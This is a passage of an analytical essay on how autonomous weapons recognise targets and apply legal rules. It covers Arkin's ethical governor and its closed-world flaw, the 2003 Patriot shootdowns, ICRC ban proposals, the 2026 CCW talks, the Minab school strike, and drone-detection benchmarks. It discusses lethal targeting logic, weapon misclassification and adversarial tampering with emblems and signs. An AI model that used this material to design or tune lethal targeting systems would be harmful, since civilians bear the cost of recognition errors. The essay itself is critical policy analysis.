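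A weapon that carried the list could check it every time. This would work at night, through dust and with an infrared sensor, which may not show a coloured emblem. The weapon would need correct coordinates and a way to establish its own position, but no understanding of the scene. The list would not protect a clinic that had opened in a tent the day before. For such cases, Devitt and colleagues propose digital signals through the Whiteflag protocol, a messaging standard that lets a hospital or convoy announce itself to parties it trusts. The protocol has reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, so it works but still needs operational trials.

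Some fighters would also paint a red cross on an ammunition store, even though this is perfidy. Galliott and Scholz reply that the attacker can ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine. If the targeting team then decides that the emblem is false, the emblem is no longer unexpected, and the weapon proceeds with the attack.

This answer protects the attacker's interests but makes the hospital somewhat less safe. A team that wrongly believes a real hospital is a command post can enter the emblem as expected, which switches off the protection just when the hospital needs it. The log would help investigators afterwards. It would be sensible to also require a second person to confirm that an emblem is false, as Arkin does for overrides.

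Someone could also tamper with an emblem so that people still recognise it but software does not. One research team put markings on stop signs that looked like wear, and an image classifier read every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Galliott and Scholz reply that when a second team used software that located each sign in the scene before classifying it, the software read all the signs correctly. They want states to share their code and images so that researchers can keep testing for such weaknesses.

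None of this helps against a force that attacks hospitals on purpose, because that force can leave the device out. A strike that passes the veto may still be unlawful, because the software has checked only a small part of what the law requires. MinAI is a good candidate for an extra check on strikes that people have already judged, but it cannot replace that judgement in a weapon that finds its own targets.

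### Choosing where and what the weapon may attack

Armies already restrict most of the autonomous weapons they use. According to the ICRC, the typical targets are missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Land mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to negotiate treaties against them.

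These restrictions make recognition easier. A missile has a speed and flight path that radar can measure, and civilians have no use for one. A missile's legal status is also stable, as is a warship's until it surrenders or its crew abandons it, but a hotel's status changes as troops come and go. In open sea or an evacuated area, a larger share of the objects in view are lawful targets, so a system with a given error rate mistakes fewer unlawful targets for lawful ones.

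Limits on area and time, which Sparrow describes as keeping a weapon on a tighter leash, reduce the chance of a mistake. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in 10,000 for a military one, and 20 civilian lorries an hour pass through its area. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack with the same recognition software is about 0.2% over one hour and about 76% over thirty days. The person who activates the weapon is also more likely to foresee what it will meet if the mission is short.

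Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, turn this reasoning into rules. They reject a single standard of control for all weapons and ask what the weapon will attack, where, and how it works. People should choose the targets by default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions:

| Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
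|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| Software selects targets and a person must approve each attack | Targets that people identified and mapped beforehand, or structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| Software selects and attacks while a person can stop it | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
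| Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

Supervised defence includes the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a strong reason for more human control if a weapon loiters, learns from data how to make decisions or flies in a swarm, because its behaviour becomes harder to predict.

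The scheme is more useful than a general demand for "meaningful" control, but it relies heavily on the person who can stop the weapon. Restricting a weapon to air defence also leaves airliners at risk. The crew of the USS Vincennes were defending a ship at sea and could have stopped the attack, but they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system operated in conditions close to those the narrow view recommends. It was a defensive weapon with a trained crew, and its intended targets were missiles. It still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

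The first was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system analysed the aircraft's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet coming in to land fitted them. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile heading straight towards them. The Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the classification.

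Patriot also had something close to a veto. It sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a correct reply would have marked the aircraft as friendly, but none came. FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's equipment, which had seemed to the crew to be working normally. Patriot depended on a protective signal as MinAI depends on an emblem, and an aircraft whose signal had failed was as exposed as a civilian without an emblem.

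The battery was in "autonomous mode" at the time, which here means that it was working without its usual links to other units, not that it fired without people. Those links might have given the crew another source of information about the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, and its operators were newly trained.

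Both countries investigated. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence.

The British inquiry found more causes. Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that the failed IFF had contributed, as had the wide classification criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary adds firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures and the battery's isolation. The inquiry thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

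On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, which the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The Patriot recognised missiles automatically, and the Pentagon's scientific advisers later recommended giving its operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

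The finding that the American crew followed the rules is the most troubling one for anyone who hopes to rely on a governor, because a governor given the same classification would have permitted the shot. A governor might also have permitted the shot on the Vincennes.

Tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, but if Iraq had acquired an unfamiliar missile, a computer programmed to detect only the known Iraqi types might have missed it and the crew might have died. Every setting involves a trade-off between false targets and missed attackers. A rule limiting autonomous weapons to military equipment would not have helped either, because both victims were flying military aircraft. A weapon following that rule would still have to identify whose equipment it had detected.

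The shootdowns do not refute the narrow view, however. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and no civilians died in either. Much of the argument for restricted settings is that mistakes will happen and fewer bystanders should be within reach when they do.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban and restrict

The ICRC bases its position on this reasoning. It wants states to adopt a binding treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. One of its experts stressed in August 2026 that it does not want to ban all such weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

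The first prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, whose functioning or effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares launching one to firing blind. It is particularly worried about weapons that keep learning after activation, because by the time they strike they may no longer behave as they did when the commander assessed them. It also doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of many drones.

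A governor might make such a weapon safer, since its fixed prohibitions would still apply no matter how the rest of the software changed. But if the learning component also classifies what the sensors detect, the governor would be applying fixed rules to changing classifications, and the ICRC's objection would remain.

The second prohibition would cover anti-personnel weapons, those that people trigger directly. A general target profile cannot capture all the signals that a person is protected. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Like Sparrow, the ICRC warns that using such weapons could amount to denying quarter, especially if a force released them in large numbers.

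The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups could also acquire or modify them. The ICRC cites the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers as precedents, and argues that a prohibition works best before armies depend on a weapon.

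All other autonomous weapons would face four kinds of restriction:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars.
- Users would have to limit how long, over how large an area and on what scale they operate.
- Users could activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A human would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene in time and switch them off. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

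The ban on anti-personnel weapons goes further than protecting civilians alone would require. If two armies face each other across empty fields, nearly everyone in view may be a combatant. The ban would also outlaw Arkin's preferred uses, such as clearing buildings and countering snipers. The ICRC answers that wounded and surrendering soldiers are present on those fields too, and that it can hardly envisage a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. That seems right for current target profiles, but whether it will always be right depends on how well machines can learn to recognise those soldiers. A permanent ban would still apply if they learned to do so reliably.

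Restricting targets to military equipment would suit a war between states with tanks and warships but would be of little use to an army fighting a militia in pickup trucks. Supporters of the rule can reply that this limit is intended, since civilians drive the same trucks.

Limiting targets to military equipment does not settle every case either. Some armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their armoured personnel carriers, so a target profile based on shape or heat could match both. The two forms of the narrow view could work together here. The setting would keep most civilians out of reach, and a MinAI-style check could look for the red cross on the vehicle's side. The ICRC's proposed ban would not prohibit this check, because a device that only cancels strikes does not select anyone to attack.

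### The Geneva talks of 2026

The forum for these proposals is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts had been preparing the elements of a possible instrument since 2024, and its chair circulated a draft report in July 2026.

Several of the draft's provisions, as the ICRC describes them, concern context. Paragraph 32 would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. Paragraph 36 would require human judgement and control and includes four practical measures to implement this. Other paragraphs would require the weapon to be tested in "realistic and variable operational environments" and to identify, select and engage targets with adequate reliability.

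Under such rules, a governor alone would not make a weapon lawful. The commander would also need good reason to expect the weapon to assess that particular place correctly for as long as it was active. Varied testing might have revealed that a Patriot battery could misclassify a landing Tornado as a missile.

But the draft omitted the two limits that would most simplify recognition. It did not ban anti-personnel weapons, and it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had, including one from December 2025. The ICRC asked the experts to add both limits but accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations. In September, the group instead adopted what Løvold calls a "heavily watered-down" report, after the United States and Russia had gradually weakened the text.

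The member states held a five-day review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist. One proposal, which a clear majority backed early in the week, would have had states negotiate the protocol by 2028.

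The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. According to Løvold, in the last hours of the talks the majority offered to leave the question of legal force open and to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped.

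States agreed to have the experts draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. On 3 December it published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) on its law and policy blog, calling on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

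The decision leaves existing law in force and adds no agreed limit on targets, areas or durations. For at least the next two years, each military will have to decide how narrow a setting its weapons need. According to the ICRC, militaries are becoming interested in loosening such limits.

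## What happens to the rules when perception is wrong

Looser limits would put autonomous weapons in places where recognition is harder. A governor stops some recognition errors from doing harm, but others cause it to permit firing. Whether an error leads to firing depends on how the governor's designers wrote the rules.

### Four errors in the 2009 algorithm

Both published simulations of Arkin's governor began with correct information, but the algorithm is explicit enough to work out on paper what it would do with wrong information. The four cases below come from that analysis, not from results that Arkin's group reported.

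Suppose τ for combatants is 0.95, and the software labels a farmer carrying a long tool as a combatant with λ = 0.97. The evidence generator posts "target is discriminated", and the farmer passes the first check. If he is inside the kill zone and away from hospitals and landmarks, none of the published prohibitions applies. A general rule against attacking civilians would not help, because the software has not labelled him a civilian. If he is standing with other farmers whom the software has also mislabelled, the group counts as a muster of troops, which the mission's orders may require the drone to attack. The collateral damage estimator then counts the men as enemy casualties, and no later step checks the label.

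Suppose an enemy convoy has parked beside a clinic whose painted emblem has faded. The software labels the convoy correctly but does not detect the clinic, so the evidence generator posts nothing about a medical facility. The condition for the prohibition on attacking hospitals therefore evaluates to false, and the governor moves on to the next check.

Undercounting bystanders can cause the proportionality check to permit a strike that exceeds its limit. Suppose ten people are sheltering under market awnings near a target and the drone detects only two. If a commander has defined "low" damage as no more than three deaths, and military necessity is at level 2, which permits low damage, the governor allows a strike that could kill ten people. The estimator uses a single figure for each release position rather than a range, so it treats two people detected in an open field the same as two detected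 beside a roof that could hide more.

The estimator's search can make both of these errors worse. It selects the release position with the lowest estimated harm, and an estimate can be low because few people are there or because the sensors missed them. The undetected clinic counts as empty ground, so a position that destroys it may score better than one that damages a detected apartment building. Decision analysts call this tendency to select options with overly favourable estimates the optimizer's curse.

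The governor handles a lawful target with a low score differently. If an enemy soldier in deep shade scores 0.90, the governor blocks the strike at the first check, and the drone can move to get a better view. The soldier may escape, or may kill somebody in the meantime. But the drone has done nothing irreversible, and the low score is a sign that another look would be useful.

### Why an undetected hospital counts as permission

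The algorithm requires positive evidence about the target, but it doesn't require evidence that the area is free of protected sites. It treats a prohibition as false unless the blackboard contains the assertions that make it true.

The prototype's rules use propositional logic, in which every statement is either true or false, so they cannot record that something is unknown. A blackboard with no hospital on it is the same whether the drone has searched the whole area or its camera has been pointing the other way. In the published algorithm, the comment beside this check reads "permission given – no violation of LOW exists" (LOW stands for the laws of war), but the software has established only that it has not found a violation.

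A system that treats anything missing from its database as false is making what programmers call the closed-world assumption. This works for a railway's booking system, because a passenger with no reservation in the database really has no reservation, but nobody has a complete database of a battlefield.

A high threshold τ could add to the problem, because it is cautious when identifying combatants but dangerous when identifying hospitals. If the software must be 95% certain before it registers a hospital, it will not record a building with a 60% chance of being one on the blackboard.

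*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) proposes a way to choose such thresholds for cameras on cars. If the user will accept *r* false alarms to avoid one missed object, the software should keep every detection with at least a 1/(1 + *r*) probability of being real. By the same reasoning, a commander who would accept blocking 99 lawful strikes to avoid hitting one hospital should have the governor register a hospital whenever the probability of one is at least 1%.

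A low threshold helps only if the detector produces a score for the hospital. As Taylor and colleagues put it, "a miss leaves no trace at run time".

### Requiring evidence that the area is clear

One remedy is to reverse the rule for protected sites. The governor would allow a strike only if the blackboard contained an assertion such as "AreaClearOfHospitals", rather than allowing it unless a hospital was listed there. The evidence generator would post this assertion only if, for example, the drone's camera had covered the whole blast area in good light and a recently updated list showed no protected site there. Missing information would then block the strike, as it already does for a doubtful target. This rule would also be closer to the duty to verify targets in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

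The drawback is that the governor would block more lawful strikes. Suppose an army proposes 1,000 strikes, ten of which would hit a protected site. Under the 2009 rule, a governor whose detector finds 70% of such sites would let three of the ten strikes through. If there were no false alarms, it would block none of the other 990.

Suppose that under the reversed rule the check wrongly clears one protected site in ten and confirms 80% of the areas that really are clear. Only one protected site would be hit, but the governor would block 198 lawful strikes, or 99 for each additional site spared.

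Whether it is reasonable for a governor to block one lawful strike in five depends on the consequences of blocking them. Many strikes can wait for daylight or a second pass, but a drone supporting troops under fire may have no time for either. Blocking that many lawful strikes would also give operators a strong reason to use the override.

How many attacks a strict governor would block also depends on the place. Over open desert, a camera could confirm that almost any area was clear. In a city, no camera could rule out a clinic in a basement, so the governor might block nearly every attack. The remedy therefore works best in the restricted settings that the middle group in this dispute already recommends.

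### A second opinion based on the same facts

Arkin's group intended the governor to force a "second opinion" before the drone used lethal force. The governor does provide a second opinion on whether an attack follows the rules. In the cemetery simulation, for example, it stopped an attack that the controller had proposed.

The governor does not independently check the facts, because it shares a perception system with the controller. If that system labels a farmer a combatant, the label leads the controller to propose an attack and the governor to allow it. The two may disagree about how to act on the same information, but neither can tell from that information that the label is wrong.

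Only information from outside the drone can contradict its sensors. In the 2009 design, that information comes from the mission data and the military's information network. A current list of hospitals could reveal the clinic with the faded emblem, if the drone received the list before launch or still had a working data link.

The governor would also need a way to resolve conflicting evidence. Suppose the sensors identify a building as a military warehouse with a score of 0.97, while a three-year-old record lists it as a school. A cautious designer could have the governor block the strike whenever such a conflict arises. Arkin's group left the question open, and Dennis and Fisher found in 2018 that the field had done little work on how to turn different kinds of evidence into statements for ethical reasoning.

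Even a well-designed method cannot detect an error that all the sources share. Several records may agree because they are copies of one another or because all are out of date.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026).

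People ran this operation with support from AI and without an ethical governor. It is relevant because outdated information remained uncorrected despite several opportunities to fix it.

The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. It had been behind its own wall since 2015 and had separate entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 but used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders.

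These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the images used for the strike were seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries.

Repeated reviews add little if every reviewer uses the same outdated images. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Independent information was easy to find, since a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

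The role of AI is disputed. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review cited reliance on Palantir's system, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

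These accounts are compatible. Analysts may have introduced the error years earlier, and reliance on the software may have made people less likely to catch it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is unclear how much of the blame the review assigns to the software.

A governor that relied on the same database would probably have allowed the strike, because its blackboard would have recorded a naval base and no school. A rule requiring evidence that the area was clear would have helped only if it limited the age of that evidence. With a one-year limit on images, for example, the governor would have held the strike until someone supplied newer ones. But it would have allowed the strike if the rule required only a database search that found no school.

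American doctrine already includes target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional and says it is unclear whether it took place for Minab. A governor could make such a check compulsory. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing the target database with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person.

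Automation matters here because the number of targets reached 13,000 within a month. If one database entry in 1,000 contained an error like the one at Minab, striking all 13,000 targets would hit about 13 protected sites. Software could compare every entry with newer sources far faster than people could, but software that used the entries without checking them would repeat the errors just as quickly.

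Someone also has to find the errors afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. The military finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, but by early July it had not ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence, according to CNN. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced that stage. But CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though American commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

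### Ninety-five percent accuracy in a crowd

Even with current information and good sensors, a weapon will flag many civilians as combatants if civilians greatly outnumber combatants. Suppose there are 5 combatants among 100 people, and the software labels 95% of each group correctly. On average, it flags 4.75 of the 5 combatants and 5% of the 95 civilians, which is also 4.75 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

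More generally, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of combatants that the software flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it flags. The share of flagged people who really are combatants is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same software, the result varies greatly from one crowd to another:

| Combatants in view | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 95% |
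| 5 in 100 | 50% |
| 2 in 400 | 9% |

Suppose only 5 people in 100 are combatants, and a commander wants 99% of the people the software flags to be combatants. If the software still recognises 95% of combatants, the share of civilians it wrongly flags must fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Recognising more combatants would hardly help. If the software flagged every combatant but still flagged 5% of civilians, the share of combatants among those flagged would rise only from 50% to 51%.

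The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so it is not a reason to prefer people over machines. But it does mean that judging a weapon's safety from its accuracy figure also requires knowing the base rate.

A second, independent look helps much more. If the software re-examines everyone it flagged, with the same 95% accuracy and unrelated errors, about 4.5 combatants and 0.24 civilians remain flagged, so 95% of them are combatants. If the second look always repeats the first result, the figure stays at 50%. If half the results are repeats and the rest are independent, it rises to only 65%.

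A different angle or sensor makes the errors less likely to coincide. A farmer's tool may resemble a rifle from above but not from the side. Another frame from the same camera a tenth of a second later adds almost no new information. The governor keeps re-evaluating its rules, but this does not help because it involves no new observation of the farmer.

Extra looks can increase the danger if the software combines them badly. Suppose a drone manoeuvres to raise a civilian's low score and may fire as soon as one look produces a score above the threshold τ. If each look has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that the drone will mistake the civilian for a target within ten looks is about 40%. A safer design would combine the results of all ten looks, including the nine or so that indicated a civilian. The published algorithm does not specify how to do this.

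### Why τ needs calibrated scores

Setting τ at 0.99 should limit civilians to 1% of the people who reach that score, but only if the scores are well calibrated for the people the weapon encounters.

Suppose engineers calibrated the software on images in which half the people were combatants, so that a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that a person was a combatant. In a crowd with 5 combatants per 100 people, the odds are 1 to 19 before the software examines a person, and the same evidence raises them only to even. The software still gives a score of 0.95, but only half the people with that score are combatants. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the share of combatants in the crowd, but an army can usually only guess it.

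The score also depends on how engineers convert the software's output into a probability. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks, although more accurate than older ones, were often overconfident. They recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score for each label by the same number, *T*, before converting the scores into probabilities. Engineers choose *T* so that these probabilities match the network's accuracy on labelled examples.

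Suppose the raw score for "combatant" is 3 higher than the score for "civilian". The usual formula turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻³), or about 95.3%. If the engineers find that *T* should be 2, the difference shrinks to 1.5 and the probability to about 82%. With τ at 0.95, this correction makes the person no longer eligible for attack, even though the image and the label have not changed.

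A value of *T* that works on clear images may not work in smoke. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods under distribution shift and found that temperature scaling often failed even when the shift was moderate.

Lehmann and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They tested 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% under complete cloud cover. Almost every model became overconfident. Under complete cloud cover, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points.

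Temperature scaling on clean images did not narrow this gap. At the middle level of cloud, it averaged 40 percentage points both before and after the correction for models trained on satellite or aerial images. Another method roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. How well the models were calibrated on clean images also gave almost no indication of which would be best calibrated under cloud, so an army that chose its software after fair-weather tests could easily choose badly.

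The results at moderate levels of cloud and noise are bad enough to matter, even though no sensible commander would rely on a camera under complete cloud cover. The models labelled whole scenes rather than people, but a governor has to recognise protected places from above. The researchers acknowledge that artificially damaged images only approximate real conditions.

Object detectors, which locate individual things in an image, have similar problems. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors perform in new conditions, notes that their confidence scores may become too high or too low, and that the error can vary with the type of object, its size and its position in the image. Raising τ for every object would therefore not be enough, because the same detector could be overconfident about people and underconfident about trucks.

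Taylor and colleagues measured how a shift in conditions affects a fixed threshold. They set a standard street-scene detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Lowering the threshold until the detector met the 20% limit at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. If a hospital detector behaved the same way, a governor that treated every alarm as a real hospital would never allow a strike at night.

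A system that uses a separate threshold for each kind of weather must also recognise the weather. The software tested for this used only camera images and could not reliably identify fog.

### Software that abstains when unsure

Many systems withhold an answer when their confidence is low, a technique called selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the software can then pass the case to a person or a more powerful model, or collect more data. Arkin's τ is a simple version of this technique applied to targets.

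The technique works if low confidence identifies the likely mistakes, as it did on clean images in Lehmann and colleagues' tests. But as the images got worse, discarding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence improved accuracy less and less, and eventually not at all. Averaged across the levels of damage, about one image in ten received a wrong label with more than 90% confidence, and a governor with τ at 0.90 would have accepted all of those labels.

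Missing evidence causes a related problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tests models that answer questions about videos, with a setting for how readily they decline to answer. It finds that even when this setting works smoothly, it may not reflect how much evidence has been lost. A designer could therefore make a drone hold its fire more often and still have it fire when a wall hides half the scene.

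Some researchers look for warning signs other than the confidence score. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adjusting the confidence scores of detectors that locate objects in three dimensions for self-driving vehicles. The adjustment depends on how densely the training examples cluster around the detector's internal description of an object. An object unlike anything in the training data can then receive a lower score even if the detector was initially confident. The method produced better-calibrated scores than standard corrections, both in familiar conditions and in conditions that differed from the training data, with cameras and laser sensors.

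This is more promising for a governor than another adjustment to τ, because it could block a strike when the scene is unfamiliar and the software is confidently wrong. But it adjusts the scores of objects the detector has found, so it would not reveal a clinic the detector missed. An enemy could also exploit it with smoke or unusual camouflage that makes lawful targets look unfamiliar, and the drone would hold its fire until someone identified the targets another way.

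## How well machines recognise people and protected places

Researchers measure how often recognition software makes mistakes by running it on images that people have already labelled. Public tests cover drone images of people and vehicles fairly well, but they cover almost none of the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful.

### What a detection score measures

Most of these tests use object detectors, programs that draw a box around each thing they find and label it. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If ten people are in view and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

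If a detector is set to report less certain finds, its recall usually rises and its precision falls. Researchers plot precision against recall across all such settings, and the area under the curve is the average precision (AP). *Attention from Above* (2026), which locates objects in drone images, uses mean average precision (mAP), the average of the AP scores for all classes. This is the usual summary figure, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

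A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A looser version of the score requires an overlap of 50%, while a stricter one averages the results at ten thresholds from 50% to 95%.

The stricter version penalises small objects heavily. Suppose a person fills a box 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector's box is three pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 54%, so the box fails nine of the ten requirements. The same three-pixel error on a truck 100 pixels wide leaves a 94% overlap, and the box fails only one. An AP of 30% for people therefore doesn't mean the detector misses 70% of them.

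The score also summarises performance across every setting, while a weapon would use only one, and good results for buses can offset bad results for pedestrians. Most importantly, it doesn't measure whether a system can tell a sniper from a medic or a child, because "person" is a correct label for all three.

### People and vehicles seen from drones

VisDrone, a widely used public benchmark, has 10,209 images that a team from Tianjin University collected with drones over 14 Chinese cities. Eight of its ten classes are kinds of vehicle. The other two are "pedestrians", who are standing or walking, and "people", who are in some other posture, such as sitting.

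In *LiG-DETR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared a new detector with about a dozen recent ones on VisDrone in October 2026. Theirs did best, with a strict mAP of 37.1%. It scored 64.4% on cars, 34.9% on pedestrians and 27.5% on people in other postures, a group that would include a wounded man on the ground.

Scores fall further on military images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on footage that European defence companies and institutes had recorded in France and Norway. The footage shows people, civilian cars and military vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks. It isn't public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

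Even on the looser measure, the best score on images taken from the air was only 27.1%. On the strict measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) in these images. People who appeared large in the image were much easier to detect, and every detector without extra training on drone images scored at least 58% on such people. Some errors that lowered the scores hardly matter in practice, such as drawing a box around a tank that left out its gun barrel.

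These detectors were trained only on civilian images, and an army that trained them on its own footage would probably get better results. Training one detector on more civilian images, from the VisDrone dataset, raised its score on images taken from the air from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered its score on those taken from the ground from 26.9% to 18.9%.

Liezenga and colleagues merged military and civilian vehicles into a single class, because detectors trained on civilian images have no category for tanks. This is the most important detail for distinction, because a detector could get a perfect score without telling a tank from a family car. They point out that a human operator would have to assess the threat.

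### Distance, weather and concealment

Distance makes people and objects harder to recognise because it reduces the number of pixels on each one. Suppose a drone's camera takes an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 200 metres of ground. A person half a metre across is then 10 pixels wide. Many detectors shrink the image to 640 pixels wide before analysing it, which leaves the person less than two pixels across.

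More than half of the labelled objects in VisDrone are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and 22% are smaller than 16 by 16, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). Zhang and colleagues enlarge parts of the image before the detector analyses them, which raised the score for small objects from 18.6% to 27.6% but made the detector much slower. On another benchmark, where the average object is under 13 pixels across, their score for people was 22.3%.

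They also measured the effect of weather and light. They trained the detector only on VisDrone images taken under cloud, then tested it in other conditions. These are the strict scores:

| Condition | Test images | All objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, as in training | 1,016 | 34.8% | 23.6% |
| Rain | 45 | 32.4% | 14.6% |
| Dusk | 711 | 30.2% | 18.9% |
| Sun | 2,201 | 28.4% | 16.9% |
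| Fog | 734 | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| Night | 1,892 | 22.0% | 9.7% |

The result for sunshine is the most surprising, because people see well in sunshine. The detector had not trained on sunny scenes. The places in the images also differ, so weather may not explain the whole drop, and 45 images are too few to conclude much about rain.

Tests in simulated conditions can make machines look better at recognition than they are. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, edited 1,700 drone images of military scenes to imitate night vision, thermal cameras and light fog. The imitation night images scored best, with a loose mAP of 70%, compared with 60% for plain greyscale. The researchers made these images by brightening greyscale ones and tinting them green, which adds no information about what is there. The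 ten-point gap probably reflects quirks of training and image processing, and it does not show how well detection works in real darkness.

Camouflage can confuse a detector even at close range. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 360 ordinary photographs to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. On a strict measure, it scored 86.6% on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8% on camouflaged ones. Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible in the ground-level photographs. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

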